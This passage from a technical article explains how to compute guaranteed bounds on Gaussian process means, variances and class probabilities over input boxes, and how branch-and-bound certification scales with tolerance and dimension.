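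| Spectral, one cosine | Σⱼ ωⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) | cos s | linear in x, so a corner of the box | O(N + d) | 2 |

The first four kernels share the same inner part and therefore the same U. They differ in how strongly ψ curves, which affects the size of the error but not its order. At a length-scale of one and close to a training point, the second derivative of ψ with respect to the squared distance is 0.25 for the squared exponential kernel and about 2.1 for Matérn-5/2. For the same weights and the same small box, the Matérn-5/2 lines therefore fit roughly eight times worse there. One length-scale away, the two values are much closer, at 0.15 and 0.22. For Matérn-3/2, the second derivative grows without limit as x approaches the training point. The order of the error stays the same because φ hardly varies so close to its minimum, which more than offsets the growth in the second derivative.

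#### Periodic kernels

A periodic kernel suits data that repeat, such as daily temperatures. Its inner part is a sum of squared sines. For this kernel, the method of Patanè and colleagues maximizes each term separately, with a stated complexity of O(Nd). That complexity is correct, but maximizing the terms separately reduces the order to one.

This weakness comes from the choice of U and not from the kernel. Sine waves with the same period add up to a single sine wave, just as parabolas add up to a parabola. For one coordinate with constant p,

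$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\sin^2\!\big(p(x-x_i)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i-\tfrac12R\cos(2px-\delta),$$

where R and δ follow from R cos δ = Σcᵢ cos(2pxᵢ) and R sin δ = Σcᵢ sin(2pxᵢ). The program can store the sines and cosines of the training inputs, so each box needs only two weighted sums per coordinate. The maximum of the combined wave over an interval lies at one of the two ends or at a peak. The cost is still O(Nd), U is now exact, and the error shrinks as w² again.

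#### Sums, products and spectral kernels

If a GP's kernel is a sum k₁ + k₂, its mean is the sum of two weighted sums with the same weights t. Bounding each one and adding the results gives a valid bound, but it can be loose because the two parts may reach their minima at different inputs. If both inner parts are sums of squared differences, as in a squared exponential plus a Matérn-5/2, the program can add their parabolas before minimizing, which keeps order two.

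For a product of two positive kernels with values u and v, lower limits u_L and v_L over the box are enough to remove the multiplication. Since (u − u_L)(v − v_L) cannot be negative,

$$uv\;\ge\;u_Lv+v_Lu-u_Lv_L.$$

The right-hand side is linear in u and v, so the program can replace each kernel with its lower line. A similar inequality gives an upper bound. The added error is at most a constant times the product of the two ranges, so it also shrinks as w². Some products need only one decomposition. For example, a squared exponential times a periodic kernel is e to the power of minus the sum of their inner parts, so ψ(s) = e⁻ˢ covers both. But the program must then maximise a parabola plus a sine wave in each coordinate, and there is no closed formula for that maximum.

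Spectral kernels build a correlation function from cosines, often multiplying each one by a bell-shaped factor that makes it fade with distance. Patanè and colleagues include them because combinations of such kernels can approximate any covariance function as closely as desired. With the fading factor, each component is a product and takes O(Nd) time. If the factor is left out, O(N + d) time is enough, because the expression inside the cosine is linear in x and the program can store Σⱼ ωⱼxᵢⱼ for every training point.

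A pure cosine component reduces the computation further. Its part of the posterior mean, Σtᵢ cos(ω·(x − xᵢ)), is a sum of waves with the same frequency and direction, so it equals a single wave, R cos(ω·x − δ). The weights t are the same for every box, so the program needs to compute R and δ only once, after fitting. Bounding each such component over a box then takes O(d) time, regardless of N. The squared exponential kernel's terms can't be combined this way because they have N different centres.

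### A kernel with a kink

The Matérn kernel with parameter 1/2, k(x, x′) = e^(−r) with r the scaled distance, is popular for rough data. It has a sharp peak at the training input. As a function of the squared distance s = r², the kernel is ψ(s) = e^(−√s), whose slope is infinite at s = 0, so it fails the smoothness condition on any box that contains a training point.

Choosing a different φ and ψ does not help. If both are differentiable, so is ψ(φ(x, x′)) in each coordinate of x, but the kernel has a kink at x = x′, so no such pair can reproduce it. Strictly speaking, the guarantee of Patanè and colleagues covers the smoother members of the Matérn family but not this one.

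Chords and tangents still give valid bounds, because ψ(s) = e^(−√s) is convex, so a chord lies above it and a tangent at any s > 0 lies below it. However, the bounds tighten more slowly as a box around a training point shrinks. In one dimension, with a length-scale of one and a small box of width w centred on a training point, s runs from 0 to w²/4. The chord then lies up to about w/8 above ψ and the midpoint tangent up to about 0.18w below it, so both errors shrink only in proportion to w. For the squared exponential kernel, the error on the same box shrinks as w⁴, because φ varies only by w²/8 there. The boxes with slower convergence also tend to matter most, since a search for the maximum of the mean often ends at a sharp peak. In boxes well away from the training points, ψ is smooth and the error again shrinks as w².

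### Large weights of opposite sign

The error E depends on the absolute weights |tᵢ|, while the mean depends on the signed weights. In a lower bound, the line for each kernel term errs in the direction that lowers the bound, so all N errors add up even where the terms themselves cancel.

Two training points close together are enough to show this. Suppose we observe, without noise, 0.05 at x = −0.05 and −0.05 at x = 0.05, and use the squared exponential kernel with length-scale one. The weights are about 10 and −10, because the two kernel terms are nearly identical and their difference must still fit the observations. The mean never exceeds 0.61 in absolute value, and its minimum on the box from 1 to 1.4 is −0.608. Using the tangent for one kernel term and the chord for the other gives a lower bound of −0.761, an error of 0.15. The error was only 0.0007 in the earlier example, which had the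 same kernel and box but training points two units apart. The crude bound is much worse here, at −2.88.

Observation noise limits the weights. Writing (K + σ²I)t = y line by line and noting that entry i of Kt is the posterior mean at xᵢ gives

$$t_i=\frac{y_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma^2}.$$

Each weight is the model's error at the corresponding training point, divided by the noise variance. With noise σ = 0.1 in the last example, the weights fall from 10 to 3.3 and the error of the bound falls from 0.15 to 0.05. But the mean shrinks by the same factor, so an absolute tolerance becomes easier to meet, while a tolerance relative to the size of the output does not.

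The identity also explains why more data can loosen the bound, as Tang and colleagues observed. In a model that fits well, the training errors are about as large as the noise, so the weights have mixed signs and a typical size of 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, their sizes add up to about 8,000, even though the mean may stay between −2 and 2. If there is one input and all the training points lie within about one length-scale of the box, Δᵢ is at most about w, and E is at most about 1,000w². Keeping the error to 0.01 then requires boxes about 0.003 wide. With a tenth as many points, boxes 0.01 wide would be enough. A first-order bound has an error of thousands of times w, so it would need boxes narrower than 0.00001.

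## Bounding the variance, and why classification costs more

A regression certificate needs only bounds on the mean, unless the engineer also wants limits on an uncertainty band such as μ(x) ± 2√v(x). Class probabilities depend on both the mean and the variance.

With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the sign of the latent mean determines the predicted class, but with three classes the variance can also affect the prediction. Suppose the latent values of classes 1 and 3 are exactly 0.1 and 0, and that of class 2 has mean 0 and an enormous variance. The softmax function turns these values into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all three exponentials. About half the time, the value for class 2 is far above the others and class 2 gets nearly all the probability. Otherwise it gets almost none. On average, class 2 gets about 0.5 and class 1 only 0.26, even though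 class 1 has the highest mean.

### Kernel values as free variables

The posterior variance is the prior variance minus **k**(x)ᵀS**k**(x), a sum over N² products of kernel values. Bounding each product with straight lines and adding the results would also add up N² errors. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* notes that an analytic bound like the one for the mean is possible, but that a convex relaxation was more efficient in practice. Patanè and colleagues also use a relaxation.

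The relaxation replaces the kernel values k(x, xᵢ) with free variables rᵢ. Each rᵢ only has to stay between the two lines already computed for its kernel term:

$$a_{L,i}+b_{L,i}\,\varphi_i\;\le\;r_i\;\le\;a_{U,i}+b_{U,i}\,\varphi_i .$$

The inner parts φᵢ are also variables. Each is a sum of d coordinate terms, which are usually curved in x, so each term also gets a linear lower and upper limit. The problem then has n = d + 2N + Nd variables: d for the input x, N for the kernel values, N for the inner parts and Nd for the coordinate terms. The constraints are all linear. Every true combination of x and its kernel values satisfies them, so optimising over the larger set they define gives valid bounds on the variance.

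The left-hand constraint in the 2021 preprint, r + a_L + b_Lφ ≤ 0, has a sign error. The lemma behind it gives the form above. For the squared exponential kernel on a small box, both r and the line a_L + b_Lφ are positive, so a solver given the printed version would report that no solution exists.

### The upper bound is a convex problem

The variance is largest where the subtracted term is smallest, so the upper bound comes from minimising **r**ᵀS**r**. S is positive definite, so this function is convex and any local minimum is also the global minimum. Standard solvers for convex quadratic programmes find this minimum, and Patanè and colleagues give the running time as O(n³).

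For N = 1,000 training points and d = 10 inputs, n is 12,010 and n³ is about 1.7 × 10¹². Ignoring constants, computing one upper bound on the variance in one box takes as many operations as 5,000 Cholesky factorisations of the same model.

### The lower bound is not

For the lower bound, the program has to maximise **r**ᵀS**r**, which is equivalent to minimising its negative, an upside-down bowl. The minimum of such a function over a region with flat sides lies at a corner, but there can be exponentially many corners, and one that is better than all its neighbours may not be the best overall. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Blaas and colleagues concluded that solving it exactly in every box would make branch-and-bound impractical, so they compute a guaranteed lower bound instead, using a method that Rosen and Pardalos published in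 1986.

The method rotates the variables to the eigenvectors u₁, …, u_N of S. With qᵢ = uᵢᵀ**r** and eigenvalues ρᵢ, the products of different variables disappear:

$$-\mathbf r^{\top}S\,\mathbf r=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,q_i^2 .$$

Each term is now a downward parabola in one variable, so its chord lies below it. The chord runs between the smallest and largest qᵢ that the constraints allow, and finding these takes two linear programmes per eigenvector, or 2N in total. One more linear programme minimises the sum of the chords. The eigenvectors depend only on S, so the program computes them once, after fitting.

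The two-point example has eigenvectors along r₁ + r₂ and r₁ − r₂. On the box from −0.5 to 0.5, the kernel values r₁ and r₂ each range from 0.325 to 0.882, so their sum could reach 1.765 if they varied independently. But one falls as the other rises, and the linear constraints capture enough of this to limit the sum to 1.347, compared with a true maximum of 1.213. With these constraints, the lower bound on the variance is 0.021, compared with a true minimum of 0.178. The quadratic programme gives an upper bound of 0.495, compared with a true maximum of 0.352.

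### What the formulas predict

Each linear programme costs O(n^2.5 log n) in the worst case. The 2,001 programmes for N = 1,000 and d = 10 then take about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly 170 times as many as the quadratic programme. The ratio between the two costs is

$$\frac{(2N+1)\,n^{2.5}\log n}{n^3}=\frac{(2N+1)\log n}{\sqrt n}\approx 2\log n\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{d+2}},$$

so the linear programmes dominate whenever N exceeds d, as it does in almost any application.

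Blaas and colleagues describe a smaller formulation with d + N variables. It bounds each kernel value directly in terms of x, without separate variables for the inner parts. The table uses the same two cost formulas for both formulations and omits constants except in the rows for fitting and the mean.

| N = 1,000, d = 10 | Operations |
|---|---|
| Fitting, one factorisation | 3.3 × 10⁸ |
| One bound on the mean | 1.7 × 10⁵ |
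| Upper bound on the variance, 12,010 variables | 1.7 × 10¹² |
| Lower bound on the variance, 12,010 variables | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Upper bound on the variance, 1,010 variables | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| Lower bound on the variance, 1,010 variables | 4.5 × 10¹¹ |

These numbers are worst-case growth rates with the constants set to one, and they predict running time poorly. Blaas and colleagues timed complete searches on images of handwritten 3s and 8s, using 1,000 training points and a 2.5 GHz laptop. When five pixels could each vary by 0.25 in either direction and the tolerance was 0.01, a search for the maximum probability took less than two seconds on average. For d = 5, the estimate for the larger formulation is 7 × 10¹³ operations to compute a single lower bound on the variance for one box, which would take 12 minutes at 10¹¹ operations per second.

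The difference probably has several causes. Linear programming solvers usually finish long before their worst-case limit. The 2N programmes for the ranges have the same constraints and differ only in what they minimise or maximise, so a solver can start each one from the solution of the last. Some boxes may also not need the lower bound on the variance, for a reason explained below. The formulas still show which step grows fastest as N increases.

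### Bounds from the centre of the box

The variance can also be bounded over a whole box without solving any programmes, using about as much computation as evaluating it at a single input. The derivation assumes a kernel with k(x, x) = 1. Let x₀ be the centre of the box and let **h** = S**k**(x₀), which takes about 2N² operations to compute.

For the upper bound, let **e** = **k**(x) − **k**(x₀). Since **e**ᵀS**e** cannot be negative, expanding it gives

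$$v(x)\;\le\;1+\mathbf k(x_0)^{\top}\mathbf h-2\,\mathbf k(x)^{\top}\mathbf h .$$

For the lower bound, consider the difference f(x) − f(x₀) under the posterior. Its variance cannot be negative either, and writing it out gives

$$v(x)\;\ge\;2k(x,x_0)-2\,\mathbf k(x)^{\top}\mathbf h-v(x_0).$$

The right-hand sides are weighted sums of kernel terms plus a constant, like the posterior mean. The lower one has one extra term, centred at x₀. The program can therefore bound both in O(Nd) operations, with the tangents, chords and procedure U that it already uses for the mean. The two right-hand sides differ by 2 − 2k(x, x₀), which shrinks as the square of the box width for a smooth kernel and does not depend on N or the noise.

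The table compares the two approaches in the two-point example, on boxes centred at 0.

| Box width | True range of the variance | Quadratic and linear programmes | Bounds from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 to 0.352 | 0.021 to 0.495 | 0.120 to 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 0.301 to 0.352 | 0.261 to 0.391 | 0.291 to 0.392 |
| 0.25 | 0.339 to 0.352 | 0.329 to 0.362 | 0.336 to 0.362 |

Both approaches have order of convergence two, so halving the width cuts the errors to about a quarter. The quicker lower bound is even tighter here than the one from the linear programmes. However, this example has only two training points, which makes it weak evidence about models with thousands. The weights **h** now multiply the tangents and chords, and if they are large and of mixed sign, the bounds loosen in the same way as those on the mean. For N = 1,000 the centre bounds take a little over 2 × 10⁶ operations,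 so software can try them first and solve the larger programmes only where they fail.

### From mean and variance to a probability

Suppose the program has limits μ_L and μ_U on the mean and v_L and v_U on the variance. For a two-class model with the scaled cumulative Gaussian (the probit), the closed form for π(x) always rises with the mean. A larger variance lowers it if the mean is positive and raises it if the mean is negative. Blaas and colleagues derive from this a rule that picks one corner of the rectangle of possible means and variances:

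$$\pi(x)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_L}{\sqrt{\lambda^{-2}+v^*}}\right),\qquad v^*=\begin{cases}v_U&\text{if }\mu_L\ge 0,\\ v_L&\text{if }\mu_L<0.\end{cases}$$

The upper bound uses μ_U, with v_L if μ_U is at least zero and v_U otherwise.

The rule can save most of the computation. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the predicted class keeps a probability of at least 0.9. If μ_L is positive, the proof uses v_U, which comes from the convex problem. If μ_L is negative, the bound is below 0.5 whatever the variance, and the program has to split the box anyway. This certificate therefore never needs v_L, so the program can skip the NP-hard problem. By the worst-case formulas, skipping it removes more than 99% of the variance computation for N = 1,000 and d = 10.

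The lower bound on the variance is needed to prove that a model is not overconfident, for example that its predicted probability never exceeds 0.99. It also matters for the full range of probabilities over a box, which Blaas and colleagues computed for 50 test points in each of three datasets to measure how robust the classifiers were.

#### The logistic function

Many classifiers use the logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) instead of the probit. Averaging it over a Gaussian has no closed form, but Patanè and colleagues show that the same corner rule applies. The probability still rises with the mean. For the variance, a standard identity for Gaussian averages gives

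$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial v}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma''(f)\big].$$

The second derivative σ″ is odd, and it is negative for positive f. If the mean is positive, the Gaussian gives more weight to each positive f than to −f, so the average of σ″ is negative and a larger variance lowers the probability.

The program therefore has to numerically evaluate one integral over a single variable at the chosen corner, and the computation this takes does not depend on N. A strict proof must also account for the integration error.

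#### Other S-shaped functions

Blaas and colleagues also give a method for any continuous function σ that never decreases. It divides the range of latent values into intervals. To get a lower bound on the probability, it multiplies the smallest value of σ in each interval by the smallest probability that the latent value falls in that interval, then adds up the products.

To find that smallest probability, the program takes the mean farthest from the middle of the interval and tries both ends of the variance range. For an upper bound, it takes the mean closest to the middle. If that mean lies inside the interval, the smallest variance gives the largest probability because it concentrates the distribution there. If the mean lies outside, the variance that gives the largest probability can fall between the two limits, because a very narrow distribution misses the interval and a very wide one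 spreads past it. A formula gives this variance exactly.

The convergence proof splits the tolerance equally between the intervals and the size of the boxes, which leads to 2/ε intervals, or 200 for ε = 0.01. Each interval can use a different worst-case mean and variance, so the resulting bound is generally looser than the corner rule. The intervals are unnecessary for the probit and the logistic function.

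### Why separate worst cases leave a linear error

The corner rule combines the worst mean with the worst variance, but the two may occur at different inputs. The crude bound on the mean has the same weakness, which affects the order of convergence in the same way.

In a small box of width w, a first-order expansion of π around the centre is enough. For coordinate j, let Aⱼ be the rate at which π changes through the mean and Bⱼ the rate at which it changes through the variance:

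$$A_j=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial\mu}\,\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial x_j},\qquad B_j=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_j}.$$

The true minimum lies (w/2) Σ|Aⱼ + Bⱼ| below the value at the centre. The corner rule lets the mean and the variance move independently, so its bound lies (w/2) Σ(|Aⱼ| + |Bⱼ|) below. The error is half the width times the difference between these sums, which works out as

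$$w\sum_{j:\,A_jB_j<0}\min\big(|A_j|,|B_j|\big).$$

The error in the probability bound is proportional to w even if the limits on the mean and variance are exact. Second-order bounds on the mean and variance therefore give only a first-order bound on the probability.

If Aⱼ and Bⱼ have the same sign in every coordinate, the linear error vanishes. This often happens between training points, where moving away from the data brings the mean closer to zero and increases the variance. But at a minimum or maximum of π inside the box, the total rate of change is zero, so Aⱼ = −Bⱼ in every coordinate. Unless both are zero, the changes in the mean and the variance then have opposite effects on π. The search has to narrow down these points, so the slow convergence is hard to avoid.

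The two-point example can serve as the latent model of a classifier with λ = 1. On the box from −1.2 to −1, the mean falls from 1.031 at the left edge to 1 at the right, while the variance falls from 0.037 to 0. The true minimum probability is 0.8413, at the right edge. The corner rule combines the mean at the right edge with the variance at the left edge and gives 0.8369, which is 0.0044 too low. Halving the box's width around the same centre reduces the error to 0.0022.

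A bound that ties the mean and variance to the same input can avoid this. *Global Optimization of Gaussian processes* covers a closely related quantity, the probability of improvement, which is the chance that an untested input beats the best value found so far. It builds convex and concave relaxations of this probability as a joint function of the mean and standard deviation, rather than taking a worst case for each separately.

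For a certificate with a fixed threshold p above 0.5, the centre bound on the variance offers a simpler way. With the probit, π(x) is at least p exactly when μ(x) ≥ z√(λ⁻² + v(x)), where z = Φ⁻¹(p). The square root is concave in v, so its tangent at v(x₀) lies above it. Replacing the square root with this tangent, and v(x) with its upper bound, gives a sufficient condition:

$$\mu(x)+\frac{z}{s}\,\big(\mathbf k(x)-\mathbf k(x_0)\big)^{\top}\mathbf h\;\ge\;z\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\lambda^{-2}+v(x_0)} .$$

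The left-hand side is a single weighted sum of N kernel terms plus a constant, with weights tᵢ + zhᵢ/s. The program minimises it over the box by replacing the kernel terms with the usual tangents and chords, and each replacement adds an error that shrinks as w². In the example, this condition certifies p = 0.84 on the whole box from −1.2 to −1. The corner rule gives a bound of only 0.8369, so it would have to split the box first.

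### More than two classes

With m classes there are m latent functions, and there is no corner rule as simple as the one for two classes. Patanè and colleagues instead use the interval method extended to m dimensions, with a grid of about 1/εᵐ cells. For three classes and ε = 0.01, the grid has about 10⁶ cells, ignoring constants.

For each cell, the program needs the smallest softmax probability of the class in question and the smallest probability that the latent values fall in the cell. The first always occurs at a corner of the cell, where that class has its lowest latent value and the others their highest. The second is an integral in m dimensions, which Blaas and colleagues split into a product of m one-dimensional integrals by fixing the latent values one after another. They then take the worst case of each factor separately, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. If the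 latent functions are correlated, the program also has to bound their covariances over the box.

With three classes, the grid is practical to compute. At fifty operations per one-dimensional integral, its 10⁶ cells take 1.5 × 10⁸ operations per box, fewer than solving one quadratic programme requires in the smaller formulation. With ten classes, the grid would have 10²⁰ cells, and a machine that processed 10¹² cells per second would need about three years for one box.

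Fitting the model and bounding the variance also take more computation when there are more latent functions. Blaas and colleagues used 1,000 training points for their two-class models but only 500 for three classes.

The engineer can avoid the grid by training m two-class models, each separating one class from all the others, and predicting the class with the highest probability. The corner rule then applies to each model, and the computation grows in proportion to m. However, the m probabilities need not add up to one, and a certificate for these models does not apply to the softmax classifier they replace.

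## Branch-and-bound and the input dimension

The bounds described so far apply to a single box. To certify a prediction to within ε, a program also needs rules for which box to bound next, when to split it and when to stop. Patanè and colleagues use the same rules for regression and classification and change only the bounds.

### One round of the search

The program keeps a list of boxes, which at the start contains only the whole region T. To find the minimum of a class probability π over T, it repeats five steps:

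1. Take the box R with the lowest lower bound off the list.
2. Bound the mean and variance over R, and turn these limits into a lower bound on π.
3. Evaluate π at a point in R. This value is an upper bound on the minimum.
4. If the gap between the two bounds on R exceeds ε, cut R in half along one coordinate and put both halves on the list.
5. Update the bounds for T. The lower bound is the smallest lower bound of any box, and the upper bound is the smallest value found so far.

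The search stops when the two bounds for T are within ε of each other. For the maximum, the program applies the same steps to −π. For regression, it uses the mean in place of π and skips the variance.

The table shows the steps of a search for the minimum of the mean in the two-point example, on the box from −3 to 3 with ε = 0.1. The search uses the crude bound, evaluates the mean at the centre of each box, and bounds both halves right after a split.

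| Box | Lower bound | Mean at the centre | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | −1.156 | 0 | split |
| −3 to 0 | −0.545 | 0.970 | discard |
| 0 to 3 | −1.156 | −0.970 | split |
| 0 to 1.5 | −1.106 | −0.871 | split |
| 1.5 to 3 | −1.020 | −0.524 | keep, discard later |
| 0 to 0.75 | −0.871 | −0.502 | discard |
| 0.75 to 1.5 | −1.106 | −1.027 | stop |

After seven boxes, the lowest bound is −1.106 and the lowest value found is −1.027, a gap of 0.079. The true minimum, −1.031, lies between them. The program could discard the box from −3 to 0 immediately, because nothing in it is lower than −0.545 and the other half contains the value −0.970. It kept the box from 1.5 to 3 on the list until it found the value −1.027.

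Discarding boxes whose bound lies above the best value found saves memory but no computation, because the search would never have chosen them. It always chooses the box with the lowest bound, and while it is running, that bound is more than ε below the best value.

A low value found early lets the search stop sooner. Patanè and colleagues evaluate π at the four points where their bounds on the mean and variance reach their extremes, and keep the lowest value. A gradient attack can also find low values. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, note that most of the effort typically goes into proving that a solution found by such local methods is close to optimal.

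In the published pseudo-code, a box does not go back on the list if its gap is at most ε. Patanè and colleagues describe the lower bound for T as the smallest lower bound on the list, which would leave out that box even if it contains the minimum. The program therefore has to store the lower bounds of these boxes as well.

### Why the search ends

To prove that the search ends, Patanè and colleagues check two conditions on the bounds. *Consistency* means that on every box, the lower bound is at or below the true minimum and the upper bound is at or above it. *Uniform convergence* means that for every ε > 0 there is a size r such that the gap between the bounds is at most ε on any box in T with a diameter of at most r. The bounds are consistent by construction, and they converge uniformly because the bounds on the mean and variance do.

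The program only splits boxes whose gap exceeds ε, and by uniform convergence all of these have a diameter above r. Repeatedly halving T produces only finitely many boxes of that size, so the program eventually stops. This argument assumes that the splits shrink a box in every coordinate. Patanè and colleagues pick the coordinate at random, so the program could keep halving the same one forever, though with probability zero. Always splitting the widest coordinate rules this out.

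An interrupted run still gives a valid result. At any moment the boxes cover T and each has a valid lower bound, so the smallest of these bounds holds for all of T. If the search in the example had stopped after five boxes, we would know that the minimum lies between −1.106 and −0.970. When a box is split, each half inherits the bounds of the original box, so the lower bound for T never gets worse.

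### Stopping at a threshold

The search does not need to reach the tolerance ε to certify a fixed threshold δ. In the example, let x\* = 0, where the mean is 0. The bounds on the undivided box from −3 to 3 are −1.156 and, by symmetry, 1.156, which is enough to certify δ = 1.2. For δ = 0.9, the claim is false because the mean is −0.970 at the centre of the third box.

To prove that a probability stays above 0.5, the program can stop splitting a box once the box's lower bound exceeds 0.5. How small the box must be depends on how far the probability is above 0.5. Where π is at least 0.7, an error just under 0.2 is small enough, whatever the value of ε. Suppose the bound's error on a box of width w is Cwᵖ. With a second-order bound (p = 2), boxes with an error of 0.2 are about 4.5 times as wide as boxes with an error of 0.01, so in five dimensions each has the volume of about 1,800 of the smaller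 boxes.

### How many boxes

In the worst case, the program cannot rule out any box until all of them are small. With 16 slices per side, a region contains 256 boxes in two dimensions and 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², in ten. For N = 1,000 training points, a machine that sustains 10¹² operations per second would take about 20 microseconds to bound the mean on all the boxes in two dimensions and about two days in ten.

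Blaas and colleagues describe the worst case as exponential in the number of "non-trivial dimensions" of T, written here as d_T. These are the coordinates that vary within T. An image of 14 × 14 pixels has d = 196 inputs, but if only five pixels can change, then d_T = 5. The program never has to split the other 191 coordinates because T has zero width in them. For the squared exponential kernel, the fixed pixels add a constant to the squared distance from each training point, and the program can compute these constants once per search. The amount of computation for the mean in each box then also depends on d_T, not on d.

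Ruling out boxes early greatly reduces the number the program has to examine. Suppose the minimum is at the centre of T, and at every level of splitting the program can rule out everything except the two slices nearest the minimum along each side of T. Then 2^(d_T) boxes survive each level, and halving every side of a survivor splits it into 2^(d_T) smaller boxes. Four levels divide each side of T into 16 slices. In two dimensions, the program examines 4 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 52 boxes instead of the full grid of 256. In ten dimensions, it examines about 3.1 million instead of 1.1 × 10¹², or 350,000 times fewer. Cutting one side at a time creates intermediate boxes, which at most double these counts.

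The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension, because the search examines 4^(d_T) boxes at each level after the first. In 20 dimensions, the same search would examine 3.3 × 10¹² boxes, three times as many as the full grid has in ten dimensions.

### The cluster around a minimum

Two surviving slices per side was an assumption, and the actual number depends on how the error of the bounds compares with how fast the function rises around its minimum. A box close to the minimum contains only slightly higher values, so even a small error can prevent the program from ruling it out. Du and Kearfott analysed the small boxes that accumulate near the minimum in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*.

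Suppose the minimum f\* lies inside T, where the slope is zero, and let λ be the smallest curvature in any direction nearby. At a distance r from the minimum, the function is at least f\* + λr²/2. On a box of width w at that distance, the lower bound is at least f\* + λr²/2 − Cwᵖ, so the program can rule the box out if λr²/2 exceeds Cwᵖ. The remaining boxes lie within r = √(2Cwᵖ/λ) of the minimum in every coordinate, and their number is roughly at most

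$$\left(\frac{2r}{w}\right)^{d_T}=\left(\frac{8C\,w^{\,p-2}}{\lambda}\right)^{d_T/2}.$$

This formula still contains the width w, while the engineer chooses the tolerance ε. Kannan and Barton connect the two. In the worst case, the search can finish with the box that contains the minimum only when Cwᵖ is at most ε. For a first-order bound this means w = ε/C, and the number of boxes becomes

$$\left(\frac{8C^2}{\lambda\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d_T/2},$$

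which grows like ε^(−d_T/2). For a second-order bound, the width cancels and the number is (8C/λ)^(d_T/2). It no longer depends on ε, but it is still exponential in d_T if 8C/λ is greater than one.

In the two-point example, the curvature at the minimum near 1.2 is about 1.48. The crude bound has order one with C ≈ 0.23, which gives about 5 boxes for ε = 0.01 and 53 for ε = 0.0001. The bound from tangents and chords has order two with C ≈ 0.006, for which the formula gives 0.18 boxes, so only the box that contains the minimum survives.

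Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, found such a threshold for second-order relaxations in general. If C is small enough, the cluster disappears. Kannan and Barton add that if C is large, a second-order bound can still leave exponentially many boxes. The table shows the effect of different numbers of boxes per side, assuming the same number in every coordinate.

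| Boxes per side | d_T = 1 | d_T = 5 | d_T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (first order, ε = 0.01) | 5 | 4,200 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 53 (first order, ε = 0.0001) | 53 | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2 (second order, any ε) | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1 (second order, small C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Du and Kearfott tested their theory on two functions of two variables, a simple bowl and the "six-hump camel back", which has two global minima. They counted the boxes left once all of them were narrower than a set width.

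| Maximum box width | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/40 | 1/80 | 1/160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, first-order bound | 119 | 236 | 467 | 927 | 1,057 |
| Bowl, second-order bound | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Six-hump, first-order bound | 105 | 149 | 291 | 571 | 1,140 |
| Six-hump, second-order bound | 35 | 23 | 29 | 29 | 27 |

In two dimensions, the formula predicts that the number doubles each time the width halves with a first-order bound, and stays constant with a second-order bound. Most of the counts fit this closely. The exception is the last step for the bowl, where the count rises by only 14%, but this does not contradict the formula, which is an upper limit. Both functions have two variables, so these tests provide little evidence about growth with dimension.

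In GP regression, the bound on the mean has order two for most kernels, so the cluster does not grow as ε shrinks. In GP classification, the corner rule for class probabilities usually has order one at minima inside the box, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 with five perturbed coordinates can make the cluster about 300 times larger.

The training data also matter, because C contains the sum of the absolute weights |tᵢ|, which tends to grow with N. The second-order formula raises C to the power d_T/2, so if a larger training set doubles C and leaves the curvature unchanged, the cluster can become 32 times larger in ten dimensions.

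#### Minima at the edge of the box

The formula for the cluster assumes a minimum inside T. In a robustness certificate, T is often a small box around a test point, and the output may rise or fall steadily across it. The minimum is then at a corner, and the function rises from there into the box at some rate g. A first-order bound leaves only the boxes within about Cw/g of the corner, and their number does not depend on w. Kannan and Barton prove that first-order bounds can suffice for some constrained problems, unlike for smooth unconstrained problems.

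When a minimum is at the edge in some coordinates and in the interior in others, only the interior coordinates make the cluster grow as ε shrinks. For example, if a probability is lowest with eight of ten pixels at their limits, a first-order bound leaves a number of boxes proportional to 1/ε rather than 1/ε⁵.

### Why a fast method for every GP is unlikely

A better algorithm probably can't avoid the exponential growth, because finding the maximum over a box is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow, even for the posterior mean. This follows from the NP-hardness of the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

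Each node i has a coordinate xᵢ that is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. A link between i and j crosses between the groups exactly when xᵢxⱼ = −1, so the division with the most crossing links maximises −Σxᵢxⱼ, summed over all links. The maximum stays the same if each xᵢ can take any value between −1 and 1, because the expression is linear in each coordinate separately and therefore has a maximum at a corner of the box.

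A GP can reproduce this expression. For each link, place four training points at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in coordinates i and j, with zeros elsewhere. Take the squared exponential kernel with length-scale L, add the kernel terms of the two points whose signs match and subtract the other two. The result is

$$4\,e^{-(\lVert x\rVert^2+2)/(2L^2)}\,\sinh\!\frac{x_i}{L^2}\,\sinh\!\frac{x_j}{L^2}\;\approx\;\frac{4\,x_i x_j}{L^4}$$

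for large L. With weights of size L⁴/4 and the right signs, the posterior mean is therefore as close to −Σxᵢxⱼ as needed. Setting the observations to y = (K + σ²I)t produces exactly these weights. For a triangle of three nodes, this takes 12 training points in three dimensions. The maximum is about 1, for example at (1, 1, −1), which corresponds to cutting two of the three links.

One more link between the groups changes −Σxᵢxⱼ by 2, so a tolerance below 1 is enough to identify the best cut. L and the weights only have to grow as a power of the network's size. A method that certified every GP in time polynomial in N, d and 1/ε would therefore solve maximum cut in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

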